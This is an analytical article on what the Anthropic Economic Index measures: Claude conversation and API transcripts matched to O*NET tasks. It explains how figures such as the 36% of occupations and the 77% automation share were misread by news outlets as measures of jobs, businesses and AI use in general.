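# Does the Anthropic Economic Index measure AI's effect on the whole economy?

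## What does the Anthropic Economic Index count?

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and datasets, begun in February 2025, in which the AI company Anthropic describes what people use its chatbot Claude for. Anthropic counts transcripts, each of which records one conversation with Claude or one exchange between Claude and a piece of software. News reports and some analysts have nonetheless read the figures as measures of how many jobs, businesses or countries AI is changing.

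Anthropic connects transcripts with work by matching them against O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O\*NET lists tasks for each occupation. Each task is a short statement of a piece of work, such as modifying software to correct errors or collecting payment for a trip. The *Task Statements* file has 18,796 rows, each tying one task to one occupation. The data come from people who hold the jobs and from occupational experts, according to O\*NET's *What's New?* page, and include ratings of each task's importance, relevance and frequency. Tasks that rate low on relevance or importance stay on the list, marked "supplemental". One task in an occupation may therefore fill most of the working day while another hardly ever comes up.

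### From a conversation to an occupation

The Index's method dates from its first paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025). The paper used more than four million conversations across all its analyses, but its main results on tasks and occupations come from one million conversations held from 16 to 23 December 2024. That sample came only from the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, the public chat site. It excluded business customers on the Team and Enterprise plans, as well as the API, through which other software sends requests directly to Claude.

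Anthropic analyzed the million conversations with an internal tool called Clio, which used Claude to process them and returned only totals, so nobody at Anthropic read them. First, a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, screened each conversation by answering yes or no to the question "Does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task?" The word "possibly" makes the screen easy to pass. A request for help with one's own diet can pass, because dietitians plan diets for a living.

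Each conversation that passed the screen then received one O\*NET task. The full list of tasks is too long to fit into a prompt, so the team first had Claude arrange it as a tree, with 12 broad headings at the top, 474 narrower ones below them and 19,530 O\*NET tasks at the bottom. For every conversation Claude picked a heading at the top, then a narrower one under it, then a task. The prompt called for the task that the assistant had performed and, where several fitted, for the most pertinent. The label therefore describes what Claude did. The user's own occupation plays no part in it. (The team also tried allowing up to three tasks per conversation, with broadly similar results.)

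Clio then dropped every task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five separate accounts, mainly for privacy and partly to reduce statistical noise. Fewer than a fifth of O\*NET's tasks appeared often enough to be kept.

In the last step, Handa and colleagues assigned each task's conversations to occupations, dividing them equally when several occupations shared the task. If 300 conversations matched a task shared by three occupations, each occupation got 100. By this count, computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of conversations, by far the largest share of any group. This figure is a percentage of conversations, while the next ones are percentages of occupations.

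### Where the 36% comes from

Handa and colleagues found that about 36% of occupations show AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks. For each occupation, they counted the tasks that met the threshold of 15 conversations and five accounts, then divided by the total number of tasks listed for that occupation. The percentage of occupations depends heavily on the share of tasks chosen as the cutoff, which here is a quarter.

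| Share of an occupation's tasks that appear in the data | Share of occupations that reach it |
|---|---|
| At least a tenth | about 57% |
| At least a quarter | about 36% |
| At least half | about 11% |
| At least three quarters | about 4% |

A quarter of physical therapists' tasks appeared in the data, including research and patient education but not hands-on treatment. For marketing managers the share was half, which included market research but not trade shows.

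An occupation can qualify on very few conversations. One with 20 tasks needs only a quarter of them, or five, to appear in 15 conversations each, so 75 conversations out of a million are enough. The rule about accounts adds little to this requirement, since the same five people could in principle supply all 75. The other 15 tasks may never appear, and none of the five people has to work in the occupation. A patient who wants a diagnosis explained or a student with an essay due can generate a conversation that counts toward someone else's profession.

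Many occupations probably exceeded that minimum by a wide margin, but the 36% would be the same if they had all barely met it, because a task counts once whether it appears in 15 conversations or 50,000.

A share of occupations also doesn't translate into a share of workers. O\*NET's 2020 release had task statements for 923 occupations, and 36% of those is a little over 300. Each occupation counts once, whether it employs thousands of people or millions. In an economy with three occupations, two employing 10,000 people each and the third a million, two thirds of occupations would pass the test if only the two small ones did, but those two would employ only about 2% of workers.

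The calculation also leaves out working hours, because it gives every task on an occupation's list the same weight. In the January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the 36% rested only on whether a task appeared in the data, and tried a measure that also includes how much of the working day each task fills and how often Claude succeeds at it. Only two of the nine tasks of data entry workers (22%) appear in the Claude data, so the simple count puts them below the one-quarter threshold. But one of those two tasks, reading and entering data from source documents, is most of the job, and data entry ranks among the highest of all occupations on the new measure. Microbiologists fell on the new measure because, although half their tasks appear in the data, the laboratory work that takes up most of their time does not. The simple count can therefore err in either direction, so the 36%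 is not a safe lower or upper bound on affected work.

The Index is even further from measuring output, because a transcript ends when the conversation does. Anthropic cannot see whether anyone used the answer or produced more because of it.

By January 2026 Anthropic reported a higher figure, with 49% of jobs showing use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and described coverage as increasing. Some of that rise is surely real, given how quickly Claude gained users and features. But the 49% combines all the reports up to that point. A task that cleared the threshold in any one of them stays in the total, so the total can never fall. Four samples will also include more rare tasks than one would, even if nobody changes what they use Claude for. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't measure how much use grew. When Anthropic (2026) added another week of data in the March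 report, the 49% barely changed, since almost every task in the new sample had already appeared in an earlier one.

### How accurate the labels are

Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand. They judged the O\*NET task acceptable in 86% of them, the middle-level heading in 91.3% and the top-level heading in 95.3%. They chose the 150 from conversations on which users had sent feedback, because those are the ones Anthropic's staff may read. They acknowledge that these conversations probably differ from ordinary use.

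An 86% score is respectable for a classifier choosing among nearly 20,000 tasks, but whether it is good enough depends on the question. If the same rate held across a million conversations, a human checker would reject the assigned task in about 140,000 of them, and a task needs only 15 conversations to count as present. Errors also take conversations away from the tasks where they belong, so it isn't obvious whether correcting them all would raise or lower the 36%.

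For a second, more direct check in the same paper, the team grouped about 2.8 million conversations into clusters of similar ones and matched the clusters, rather than individual conversations, to O\*NET tasks. The correlation between the two approaches was 0.95 or higher for broad occupational categories, but fell as low as 0.70 for single occupations and 0.47 for single tasks. Handa and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement to overlap in O\*NET, where many statements have nearly the same meaning. That is a fair explanation, though the second run also covered different weeks and skipped the occupational screen. A statement like "computing tasks dominate" is therefore well supported. The 36% figure is less certain because it depends on which individual tasks appear, and the two approaches agreed least on those.

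Neither check shows whether the user was working, so the team classified that separately. It found that 23% of the conversations that had passed the screen were non-work, with coursework making up 5% to 10%. The other 77% included conversations that Claude had rated only as "possibly" work. A year later, Anthropic sorted Claude.ai conversations into work, coursework and personal use, and classified 46% as work. The two results are not comparable because the questions and samples differ, but the later one better indicates how much ordinary chat is unrelated to anyone's job.

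Handa and colleagues point out that most non-work conversations still match an occupational task in a meaningful way. Someone planning their own diet, for example, is doing what a dietitian does, and someone planning a holiday is doing what a travel agent does. If people stop paying dietitians because Claude will plan their meals, dietitians will lose business, and a count restricted to dietitians' own use of Claude would miss that. But the count adds the two kinds of use together, so it can't distinguish a dietitian who uses Claude to see more clients from a former client who no longer needs a dietitian, even though these have opposite implications for the profession.

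### Automation and augmentation

The Index also sorts transcripts by how the user and Claude divide the work. Claude assigns each one to one of five patterns, which Anthropic then groups under two headings. Anthropic (2025) published this breakdown when it launched the Index:

| Pattern | What happens | Heading | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over a task with little further exchange | Automation | 27.8% |
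| Feedback loop | The user reports results, such as error messages, until the task is done | Automation | 14.8% |
| Task iteration | The user and Claude refine a piece of work together | Augmentation | 31.3% |
| Learning | The user wants an explanation | Augmentation | 23.3% |
| Validation | The user has Claude check work already done | Augmentation | 2.8% |

That makes 43% automation and 57% augmentation. (This 57% is unrelated to the 57% of occupations in the earlier table.) Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand and agreed with the chosen pattern in 90.7% of them.

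Economists use "automation" to mean that technology takes over work people used to do, and "augmentation" to mean that it makes people's own work more valuable. The Index's labels instead describe how the user and Claude interact in a conversation. A pupil who pastes in a geometry problem and copies out the answer counts as automation, even though no worker had been doing the pupil's homework. If a firm let its copywriter go and a manager drafted the advertisements in a long back-and-forth with Claude, that conversation would count as augmentation. A majority for either label is therefore weak evidence about whether AI is helping workers more than it is replacing them.

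Comparisons over time also require care, because Anthropic has changed the model that labels the conversations. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that automation had reached 49% of Claude.ai conversations in August 2025, passing augmentation for the first time. Relabelling the same conversations with the previous report's model gave 45%, which was still an increase since the start of the year. Changing the classifier therefore moved the result by four points, as much as the fall in automation that Anthropic announced in its next report, which used yet another classifier. Directive conversations fell further over the same period, from 39% to 32%. That drop is harder to attribute to the labelling, although nobody can rule out labelling as the cause without running both models over both samples.

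### How the data changed after the first report

Anthropic has kept the matching to O\*NET throughout while changing much of what surrounds it.

| Report | Data | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude.ai, chiefly 16–23 December 2024 | Task matching; automation and augmentation |
| March 2025 | Claude.ai, February and March 2025 | Data on clusters of similar conversations |
| September 2025 | Claude.ai, 4–11 August 2025; API, August 2025 | API traffic; countries and US states |
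| January 2026 | Claude.ai and API, 13–20 November 2025 | Five new kinds of measure |
| March 2026 | Claude.ai and API, 5–12 February 2026 | Choice of model; new and long-standing users compared |
| June 2026 | Samples taken every day | Type of output; user survey |

Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025) data repository holds the second release in a folder dated 27 March 2025. The September report made the biggest change by adding requests that software sends to Claude, mostly on behalf of businesses and developers. Appel and colleagues sampled a million of these requests from customers who account for about half of Anthropic's API traffic. They classed 77% as automation and 12% as augmentation.

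The unit of counting changed at the same time. A Claude.ai transcript is a whole conversation, however long, while an API transcript is one prompt and one response, sometimes taken from the middle of a longer session. Iteration is hard to recognise in a single exchange, so part of the gap between API traffic and Claude.ai may come from how Anthropic divides the records. Appel and colleagues' simpler explanation, that companies build software to hand tasks over, very likely accounts for most of the difference. The unit also affects the task counts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, breaks a coding job into many small API calls, and, according to the March 2026 report, each call gets its own task label. An afternoon of debugging might be one transcript on Claude.ai and many in the API data.

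Anthropic added five kinds of measure to the index in January 2026: task complexity, the skill involved, purpose (work, coursework or personal), how much Claude decides for itself, and whether Claude succeeds. Claude produces all five by answering questions about the transcripts, so it rates its own success. Anthropic tested the new classifiers against human ratings on small samples and calls them directionally accurate, meaning they should rank things in roughly the right order even where the exact values are off.

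In June 2026 Anthropic replaced its one-week samples with a continuous sample that includes some conversations from every day. The earlier samples could fall in unusual weeks. The first report covered the week before Christmas, and the fifth covered a week when students in several countries were on winter break. The June 2026 report also labels what each conversation produced, such as an explanation, a document or a piece of code, and adds Cowork, a product for longer tasks that Claude carries out largely by itself. It includes the first results of a survey, launched in April 2026, that links the answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. Anthropic knows these people's occupations because the survey asked for them. They are all fairly regular Claude users, though, because Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the weeks it studied.

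## How did figures about Claude become claims about jobs and businesses?

Anthropic published its first figures on API traffic in September 2025, classing 77% of the sampled transcripts as automation and 12% as augmentation. By the next day, several news outlets were reporting the 77% as a share of businesses instead of transcripts, and some were presenting it as evidence that AI is replacing workers.

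Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) stayed closest to the original. It reported the 77% as a share of companies' use of Claude and explained that the figure came from API traffic, although its headline said "AI" instead of "Claude". Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Releases Report that Suggests AI Has 'Potential' to Displace Workers* for Entrepreneur magazine, changed the share of use to a share of businesses, writing that 77% of them were automating work with Claude. Rogelberg (2025) made the same change in *Anthropic data confirms Gen Z's worst fears about AI* for Fortune, as did Landymore in *Anthropic Report Finds Dire News About AI's Effects on Job Market* for the technology site Futurism. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) rounded the figure to three quarters of companies. Tech.co's *Anthropic Study* still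 reported a share of use, but of AI in general.

| Source | Wording | What the figure is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues | "77% of API transcripts show automation patterns" | Transcripts |
| Bloomberg | "companies' usage of Anthropic's Claude AI software" | Companies' use of Claude |
| Tech.co | "77% of enterprise customers' AI use" | Companies' use of AI |
| Shibu | "most businesses (77%) are using its Claude chatbot to automate work" | Businesses |
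| Rogelberg | "77% of businesses using the company's Claude AI software" | Businesses that use Claude |
| Landymore | "77 percent of businesses using Anthropic's Claude AI software" | Businesses that use Claude |
| Semafor | "Three-quarters of companies working with Claude" | Businesses that use Claude |

### Transcripts and businesses

A share of transcripts can't be read as a share of businesses, because some businesses produce far more transcripts than others. Suppose ten firms use Claude. One has built it into an invoicing system that produces 770 transcripts, all of them automation. The other nine produce 230 in total, all collaborative. Automation then makes up 77% of transcripts, but only one firm in ten is automating anything. The transcript figure can also understate the share of firms that automate. If each of the ten firms produced 100 transcripts, 77 of them automation, the figure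 would still be 77%, but every firm would be automating.

Appel and colleagues describe their pool of customers as accounting for about half of API traffic, which doesn't show how many firms it includes. Customers probably differ widely in how much they use the API. A company with Claude inside a popular product may send a request every time a user opens a feature, while a firm still testing Claude may send a handful a week. Anthropic also describes its API customers as businesses and developers, so some may be individuals.

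Reporting that 77% of businesses automate and 12% collaborate also makes it sound as if each business does one or the other. A business can do both, for example by having Claude sort invoices and working with it to draft advertisements. Landymore applied the 77% to businesses and, in the next sentence, the 12% to "AI usage".

The mix of traffic can change even when no firm changes its habits. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that automation had fallen sharply in the API data. By then Claude Code had grown to a large share of the sampled traffic. If programmers' requests involve more back-and-forth than other API traffic, that growth alone could have lowered the automated share. Someone who took the 77% to be a share of businesses would have concluded that many companies had stopped automating.

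### Claude and AI in general

Replacing "Claude" with "AI" may distort this finding less than others. Companies usually connect software to a model to hand tasks over, so API traffic at OpenAI or Google may well lean toward delegation too, but nobody can use Anthropic's data to measure how strongly. Landymore told readers that the report covered only Claude and might not apply to ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, but still called it a "useful barometer".

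API traffic doesn't cover all of a company's use of Claude. Employees also chat with Claude through the Team and Enterprise plans, but the September samples included only the API and the Free and Pro plans. One would expect more collaboration in those chats than in API traffic, since the split on Claude.ai was nearly even. Bloomberg's phrase "companies' usage" is therefore broader than what Anthropic measured, as is "77% of business uses", which Appel and colleagues themselves use in their introduction.

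Semafor reported that "businesses use AI for automation more than collaboration," a finding about some customers of one AI company. A reader could easily take it to describe businesses in general. Appel and colleagues cite a US Census Bureau survey from August 2025 in which only 9.7% of firms reported using AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks.

Tech.co also wrongly credited Anthropic with the finding that 40% of US employees use AI at work. Appel and colleagues cited that number from the polling company Gallup at the start of their report. It comes from a survey and counts employees, so it differs in method and unit from the Claude figures that follow it. It also differs from the Census figure, because employees can use AI at work in firms that report no AI use in production.

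### Delegated tasks and lost jobs

The Index labels a delegated task as automation whether or not a worker used to do it. Showing that this automation led to job losses would require evidence about employment, which the API data don't contain. But Shibu called AI "a catalyst for replacing jobs" based on the report, and Landymore wrote that companies are mainly using AI "to automate their jobs". Rogelberg's headline called automation a massive threat to entry-level jobs.

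Much of the material on jobs in these articles came from sources other than Anthropic's data. Each article cited a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within a few years. Amodei made that forecast months before the API figures came out. Rogelberg also drew on a Stanford study of young workers' employment and an interview with a Harvard economist. These are reasonable sources for an article about entry-level work, but they don't show that Anthropic's data confirms anyone's fears. Further down, Rogelberg's article reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, said Anthropic's report wasn't meant to draw conclusions about AI's future effect on the labor market.

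Bloomberg asked Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, whether the report supported Amodei's prediction. She answered, "We don't know. This data shows something new is happening," according to the longer version of the story carried by Claims Journal (2025). McCrory also couldn't tell whether automation had increased because Claude could do more or because people had become more willing to delegate.

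But Anthropic had also raised the subject of job losses. Appel and colleagues concluded that the 77% "suggests enterprises use Claude to delegate tasks", and that this might displace workers whose roles are most open to automation. They were more cautious in the next paragraph, where they wrote that complex tasks require information that may be scattered across a company, so employees who know it could become more valuable. Shibu quoted the passage on displacement but not the one that follows. In its own summary of the report, Anthropic gave the correct unit, "77% of our API conversations", but also wrote that "major labor market implications could be on the horizon".

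Reporters are therefore responsible for turning figures about transcripts into claims about businesses. Neither of Anthropic's texts does this, though a phrase like "enterprises use Claude to delegate tasks" makes the mistake easy to make. Anthropic and the reporters share responsibility more evenly for the link to job losses, since Anthropic offered it as a possibility and the headlines left out most of the doubt.

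### How the press reported the 36%

The best-known figure from the February 2025 report is that about 36% of occupations showed AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks. VentureBeat, a technology news site, quoted the figure accurately but introduced the report as a view of how businesses and professionals use AI, even though the sample excluded Anthropic's business customers.

For the technology site eWeek, Johnivan (2025), in *Understanding AI's Impact on the Economy*, changed occupations to people and wrote that "36% of users use AI in at least 25% of their associated tasks". Anthropic couldn't have calculated that, since it didn't know what its users did for a living. Yet the same article has a section on the fine print, which explains that the data came only from the Free and Pro plans and that nobody could verify whether the use was for work. (It also describes the data as self-reported.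 Handa and colleagues had analyzed transcripts partly to avoid relying on self-reports.)

Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* reported that 37.2% of queries fell under computer and mathematical work, but didn't give the 36% figure. It added that the 37.2% might reflect Claude's popularity among programmers, a caveat many other articles lacked. It also described the result as adoption "among workers". The reporter had some excuse for this, because Deep Ganguli, who led Anthropic's societal impacts team, told Axios that the researchers had filtered the sample down to conversations "actually about work". But Handa and colleagues classed 23% of the conversations that passed the filter as non-work.

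Marketing AI Institute's *Anthropic's New "Economic Index" Reveals Who's Really Using AI for Work* reported the figure as a share of occupations and passed on several of Anthropic's caveats. It also quoted the institute's founder, Paul Roetzer, who thought that few of the general public knew or used Claude, so data from ChatGPT might look different. This is a good reason not to treat Claude's mix of tasks as typical. But the same count on ChatGPT could well be higher than 36%, because a broader public would probably bring a wider range of tasks over the threshold of 15 conversations.

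The institute's article also concluded that most professionals seem to use AI as a collaborator. But the 57% figure is a share of conversations, so it doesn't show how most professionals use AI. Other outlets later made the same mistake with the 77% figure, though their conclusion was less reassuring.

### Anthropic's caveats and its own wording

When Anthropic announced the first report, it wrote that it did not claim to have "a representative sample of AI use in general", partly because it advertises Claude as a coding model. It also couldn't be certain whether someone was using Claude for work, since a person who asks for editing advice may be writing a novel as a hobby. Anthropic didn't know what people did with the answers either. A user might have Claude write a whole memo and then rework it by hand, which would count as automation even though it was augmentation.

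Handa and colleagues added that they may overestimate use in some occupations, because a request for a basic omelette recipe, for example, doesn't require a cook's expertise. They called their findings an "imperfect snapshot". A reporter who read either text to the end could have avoided most of the errors above.

The claims around those caveats are much broader. The announcement opens with a promise of the "clearest picture yet" of AI in tasks "across the modern economy", a line Axios repeated. Its main findings refer to 36% of *occupations*, but further down this becomes "roughly 36% of jobs". In labor statistics, occupations and jobs differ, and to most readers 36% of jobs means something like 36% of the positions people hold.

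In the announcement, Anthropic also treats the 57% augmentation share as evidence that AI was working with people more often than replacing them. The label describes only the conversation, so Anthropic couldn't know that.

The paper by Handa and colleagues has similar lapses. They write that AI has begun to reach tasks "across a substantial portion of the workforce", but they counted occupations without weighting them by employment. They also write that their method, unlike surveys, records AI use as it naturally occurs "in the workplace", though they concede elsewhere in the paper that some of the use is personal.

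Handa and colleagues' comparison with an earlier forecast shows how mixing up workers and occupations can mislead. In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US *workers* could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models. Handa and colleagues compared this with their own finding that about 57% of *occupations* showed AI use in at least a tenth of their tasks. They described current adoption as lower than the forecast but possibly moving toward it.

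The two percentages can't support that conclusion, because one is an estimate of what might happen to workers and the other is a count of occupations whose tasks had turned up in a sample of chats. Depending on their size, those occupations could employ more than 80% of workers or far fewer than 57%, so the gap of 23 percentage points doesn't measure how far adoption has to go. The paper makes a similar comparison between the 36%, which is a share of occupations, and a forecast that language models could eventually automate about half of all tasks.

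Anthropic is more to blame for the misreading of the 36% figure than for the misreading of the 77% figure. Johnivan misreported the 36% as a share of users, but anyone who wrote that AI had reached 36% of jobs, or a large part of the workforce, was repeating what Anthropic had published.

### From 36% to 49%

The figure had reached 49% by January 2026. It is a cumulative total, so pooling alone tends to raise it. Anthropic (2026) disclosed the pooling in its summary ("Pooling data across reports"), as did Appel and colleagues in the full version ("Combining across reports"), but neither mentioned this effect beside the figure.

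Press coverage left out the disclosure. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reported that 49% of jobs "can now use AI" for a quarter or more of their tasks. That wording omits both Claude and the pooling, and it presents a record of past use as a statement about ability. Claude may be able to do a task for a year before 15 people ask for it. People may also keep asking for something it does badly, and the count includes those attempts.

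In the Fortune newsletter *Worried about AI taking your job?*, Goldman (2026) likewise treated the increase as growth in what Claude can do. Goldman put the new figure at 44%, which doesn't match Anthropic's, and wrote that it was up from 36% "in the last report". The 36% came from the first report, almost a year earlier, so the newsletter's wording made the whole increase seem to have happened since September. Axios had made a similar mistake about the dates and corrected it.

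Axios opened by reporting that AI is mostly helping people do their jobs "instead of putting people out of work". It supported this with the share of augmentation, which it described as 52% of work on the Claude site. The 52% is a share of all conversations in the sample, fewer than half of which were for work. Axios did warn readers that Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary. Four months earlier, an automation figure from the same series had been presented as confirming Generation Z's worst fears, but neither figure measures what happened to anyone's job.

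### From successful conversations to a class divide

In March 2026 Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had a 10% higher success rate in their conversations than more recent users. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* described this as "a skills gap hardening into a class gap" and reported signs of a two-tier workforce.

The difference in success is about five percentage points. It falls to about three when Anthropic compares users within the same narrowly defined tasks, and is about four once it also accounts for the model, the country and the type of use. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. The comparison is between older and newer accounts in a single week, so a student who joined in 2023 counts as experienced and a law firm partner who joined last month counts as a newcomer. It includes no information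 on users' income or social class, and it doesn't follow anyone over time, so it can't show a gap becoming entrenched.

Axios printed the most important objection, that sophisticated people may have signed up first or that those who got poor results may have left. Anthropic doesn't observe people who have stopped using Claude. If half of the early users had given up in frustration, the rest would look more skilled even if none of them had learned anything. The article countered this objection with its writers' "personal experience", including one writer's progress over about six months of using AI. That experience makes it plausible that users learn, but it doesn't help distinguish learning from selection.

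Anthropic had already suggested part of what Axios reported. It wrote that the differences in success "could deepen inequalities in the labor market", and that such a process "may already be unfolding". In the report, it offered learning through practice as one of several possible explanations. McCrory was more definite with Axios, saying that the analysis "shows you can develop skills" that make you better at getting value from a language model. Axios wrote without qualification that AI is creating a new form of economic inequality.

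Built In's *AI Probably Won't Take Your Job*, an article on a site for technology workers, reported that experienced Claude users have "greater career success" than newer ones. This changed the meaning of success, which in Anthropic's data refers to individual conversations and can include Claude suggesting suitable food for a party.

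## How different are Claude's users from the wider economy?

Figures about Claude could stand in for the whole economy if Claude's users resembled the workforce, but they don't. When it launched the Index, Anthropic compared the occupational mix of its first sample with US employment:

| Occupational group | Share of Claude conversations | Share of US workers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 37.2% | 3.4% |
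| Arts, design and media | 10.3% | 1.4% |
| Office and administrative | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| Transportation | 0.3% | 9.1% |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Computing's share of conversations was about eleven times its share of workers, while transportation's was about a thirtieth. Even a perfect record of all AI use would probably overrepresent computing and underrepresent transportation, because a language model can fix code but can't drive a truck. Anthropic also cites research by Bick and colleagues (2025) as evidence that white-collar workers are far more likely to adopt AI. The table therefore combines two differences, one between AI users and other workers and one between Claude's users and other AI users. Separating them requires data from another chatbot.

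### Programming on Claude and ChatGPT

In September 2025 Semafor compared Claude's figures with those for OpenAI's ChatGPT. Computing tasks made up 36% of Claude use but less than 8% of ChatGPT use. In another 18% of ChatGPT queries, people were looking for specific information, as they would with a search engine. The categories may not match exactly, but differences in labelling are unlikely to explain a more than fourfold gap in computing use.

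The relative size of the two services also matters. If people hold nine conversations with ChatGPT for every one with Claude, and computing makes up 8% of ChatGPT conversations and 36% of Claude conversations, it makes up about 11% of the total. Applying Claude's figure to both services would then overstate computing's share more than threefold.

Computing's share of Claude.ai conversations peaked at 40% in March 2025 and had fallen to 34% by November. In February 2026 Anthropic put it at 35%, and the June 2026 report describes it only as comparable to 30%. Over the same period coding grew in the API data, from 44% of traffic in August 2025 to roughly half by February, if one applies the 14% increase that Anthropic reported. (Anthropic also reported an 18% decrease on Claude.ai since August, which doesn't fit a move from 36% to 35%. The direction of the shift is more certain than its size.)

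Anthropic attributes part of the shift to Claude Code, whose requests appear in the API data. Coding's share of Claude.ai use can therefore fall because programmers have switched products, even if they use Claude more than before. New users have also brought more casual requests, and between November and February personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations. Claude.ai may be becoming more like a general chatbot while the API becomes more specialized. Even so, Anthropic described Claude's use in March 2026 as complex, high-value work that is "not broadly representative of the US economy".

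### The people behind the conversations

These shares all describe tasks, but Anthropic's June 2026 survey of about 9,700 randomly sampled users describes the people using Claude. Roughly 30% worked in computing, compared with 4% of US workers, so programmers are heavily overrepresented among respondents as well as in the conversations.

Managers made up 23% of respondents, compared with 7% of US employment, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers seem to use Claude mostly for work that O\*NET lists under other occupations.

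In the World Bank's *From predictions to practice*, Demombynes, Langbein and Weber found relatively low use among managers in the November 2025 data. They suggested that privacy concerns, lack of time or company culture might explain it. They missed a simpler explanation suggested by the survey, which is that managers do use Claude but the task labels assign their conversations to other occupations.

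The World Bank economists also wrote that teaching professionals account for 24% of use in middle-income countries. But Anthropic explains that the education category consists mostly of help with coursework and preparing teaching materials, and coursework is most common in poorer countries, so many of these "teaching professionals" are probably students. The economists cite separate evidence that more than half of teachers in many middle-income countries use AI, but that doesn't show who was using Claude.

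Anthropic says the survey doesn't represent the general population. Users chose whether to answer, and the results leave out infrequent users. Of the remaining respondents, 86% said AI had made their work faster, but people who tried Claude and found it useless would rarely have stayed long enough to be counted.

Only 12% of respondents were women. The automated share of their sessions was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's, even after Anthropic accounted for occupation. If that gap held in a sample that was half women, the average automated share would be almost three points lower. An unbalanced sample can therefore distort findings about how people use Claude, as well as who uses it.

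### Surveys of people and firms

Usage data leaves out people who don't use Claude, so Anthropic also ran the Anthropic Public Record, a nationally representative survey of 51,993 Americans, in November and December 2025. The survey covers attitudes to AI and includes people who never use it.

Other sources count different things. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, tracks what US businesses spend on AI through Ramp, a corporate card and payments company, and found a 1.65% rise from September to October 2026. Microsoft put global adoption of generative AI at 16.3% in the second half of 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Adoption Expansion Warned to Deepen Gap Between Rich and Poor Nations*. In September 2025, Anthropic cited adoption figures of 9.7% of firms from the Census Bureau and 40% of employees from Gallup.

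| Source | What it counts | Who can appear in it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Index samples | Conversations and API exchanges | Claude users |
| June 2026 Index survey | People | Regular Claude users who chose to answer |
| Anthropic Public Record | People | The US public, including non-users |
| Gallup | Employees who use AI at work | US employees |
| Census Bureau | Firms that recently used AI in production | US firms |
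| Ramp | Money spent on AI | Businesses that pay through Ramp |
| Microsoft | People who use generative AI | The world's population |

These measures can change independently. If a company switched its invoicing software from an OpenAI model to Claude, Anthropic would record more API traffic, but the Census Bureau would still count one firm using AI. Ramp's total would change only if the company's bill changed. The Census Bureau and Gallup at least count the right units for measuring how many firms or workers use AI, but they show far less about what people do with it.

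### Comparing countries

To compare countries of different sizes, Anthropic calculates the Anthropic AI Usage Index:

Anthropic AI Usage Index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of working-age population

On the Anthropic AI Usage Index, a score of 1 means that a country uses Claude as much as its population would predict. Denmark scored 2.1 in November 2025, about twice that level. Despite its name, the index counts only the use of Claude, not other companies' AI.

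In a hypothetical world of two countries, each has ten million working-age people who together hold ten million AI conversations a week. In the first country, 20% of those conversations are with Claude, and in the second, 5% are. The rest are with ChatGPT. The first country then has two million Claude conversations and the second has half a million, or 80% and 20% of the total. Dividing these shares by each country's 50% share of the population gives scores of 1.6 and 0.4. The first country appears to use four times as much AI as the second, although both use the same amount.

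The score is also relative. If every country doubled its use of Claude, no score would change. A country's score falls if its use grows more slowly than the world's.

The kind of person who uses Claude also varies between countries. Anthropic suggests that technical early adopters still dominate in countries where few people use it. Differences between Claude users in India and Denmark may therefore reflect who has signed up in each country more than differences between the two workforces.

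Within the United States, Anthropic found that the share of workers in computing occupations accounts for nearly two thirds of the variation between states in Claude use per person. A state's high score may therefore partly reflect how many programmers live there. In January 2026, Anthropic estimated that states would reach roughly equal use per person in two to five years, then in March revised this to five to nine years. Claude could spread to new states because more people there take up AI or because ChatGPT users switch, and the scores would be the same either way.

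Anthropic often describes Claude use as AI use in general. Its September 2025 summary concluded that "the adoption of AI appears remarkably uneven", and it still describes its dashboard as showing "the shape of AI adoption across the world". Axios did the same in its headline, *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025). Claude scores were about four times as high in rich countries as in middle-income ones, which the World Bank economists reported as "four times lower AI adoption" in the latter.

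### The Financial Times headline

In January 2026, Hammond, Criddle and Murray covered Anthropic's new report for the Financial Times in *Rich countries’ greater use of AI risks deepening inequality, Anthropic warns*. Anthropic's Peter McCrory told the newspaper that if productivity gains materialize in places that adopt AI early, "you could see a divergence in living standards". The Hans India's *Anthropic Warns AI Boom Could Deepen Global Inequality as It Enters India* repeated the quotation and the warning.

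In *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), Ilan Strauss of the AI Disclosures Project called the claim about living standards "a hypothesis in search of evidence". Strauss pointed out that a country with little Claude use may prefer ChatGPT or a local product. The country figures also come from Claude.ai, where fewer than half of conversations are for work, so they are weak evidence of what firms are doing. And Anthropic hadn't estimated how AI use affects growth, wages or investment in different countries.

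This criticism is largely right. McCrory's remark depends on productivity gains that the usage data don't measure. Anthropic's report estimates US productivity growth but doesn't compare the gains in rich and poor countries.

Appel and colleagues had already given the same warning as the newspaper in the September 2025 report of Anthropic's *Economic Index*. They wrote that AI's benefits "may concentrate in already-rich regions", possibly increasing global inequality, if productivity gains are larger where adoption is high. The headline kept some of that caution with the word "risks", but a reader would still assume that Anthropic had measured AI use in general.

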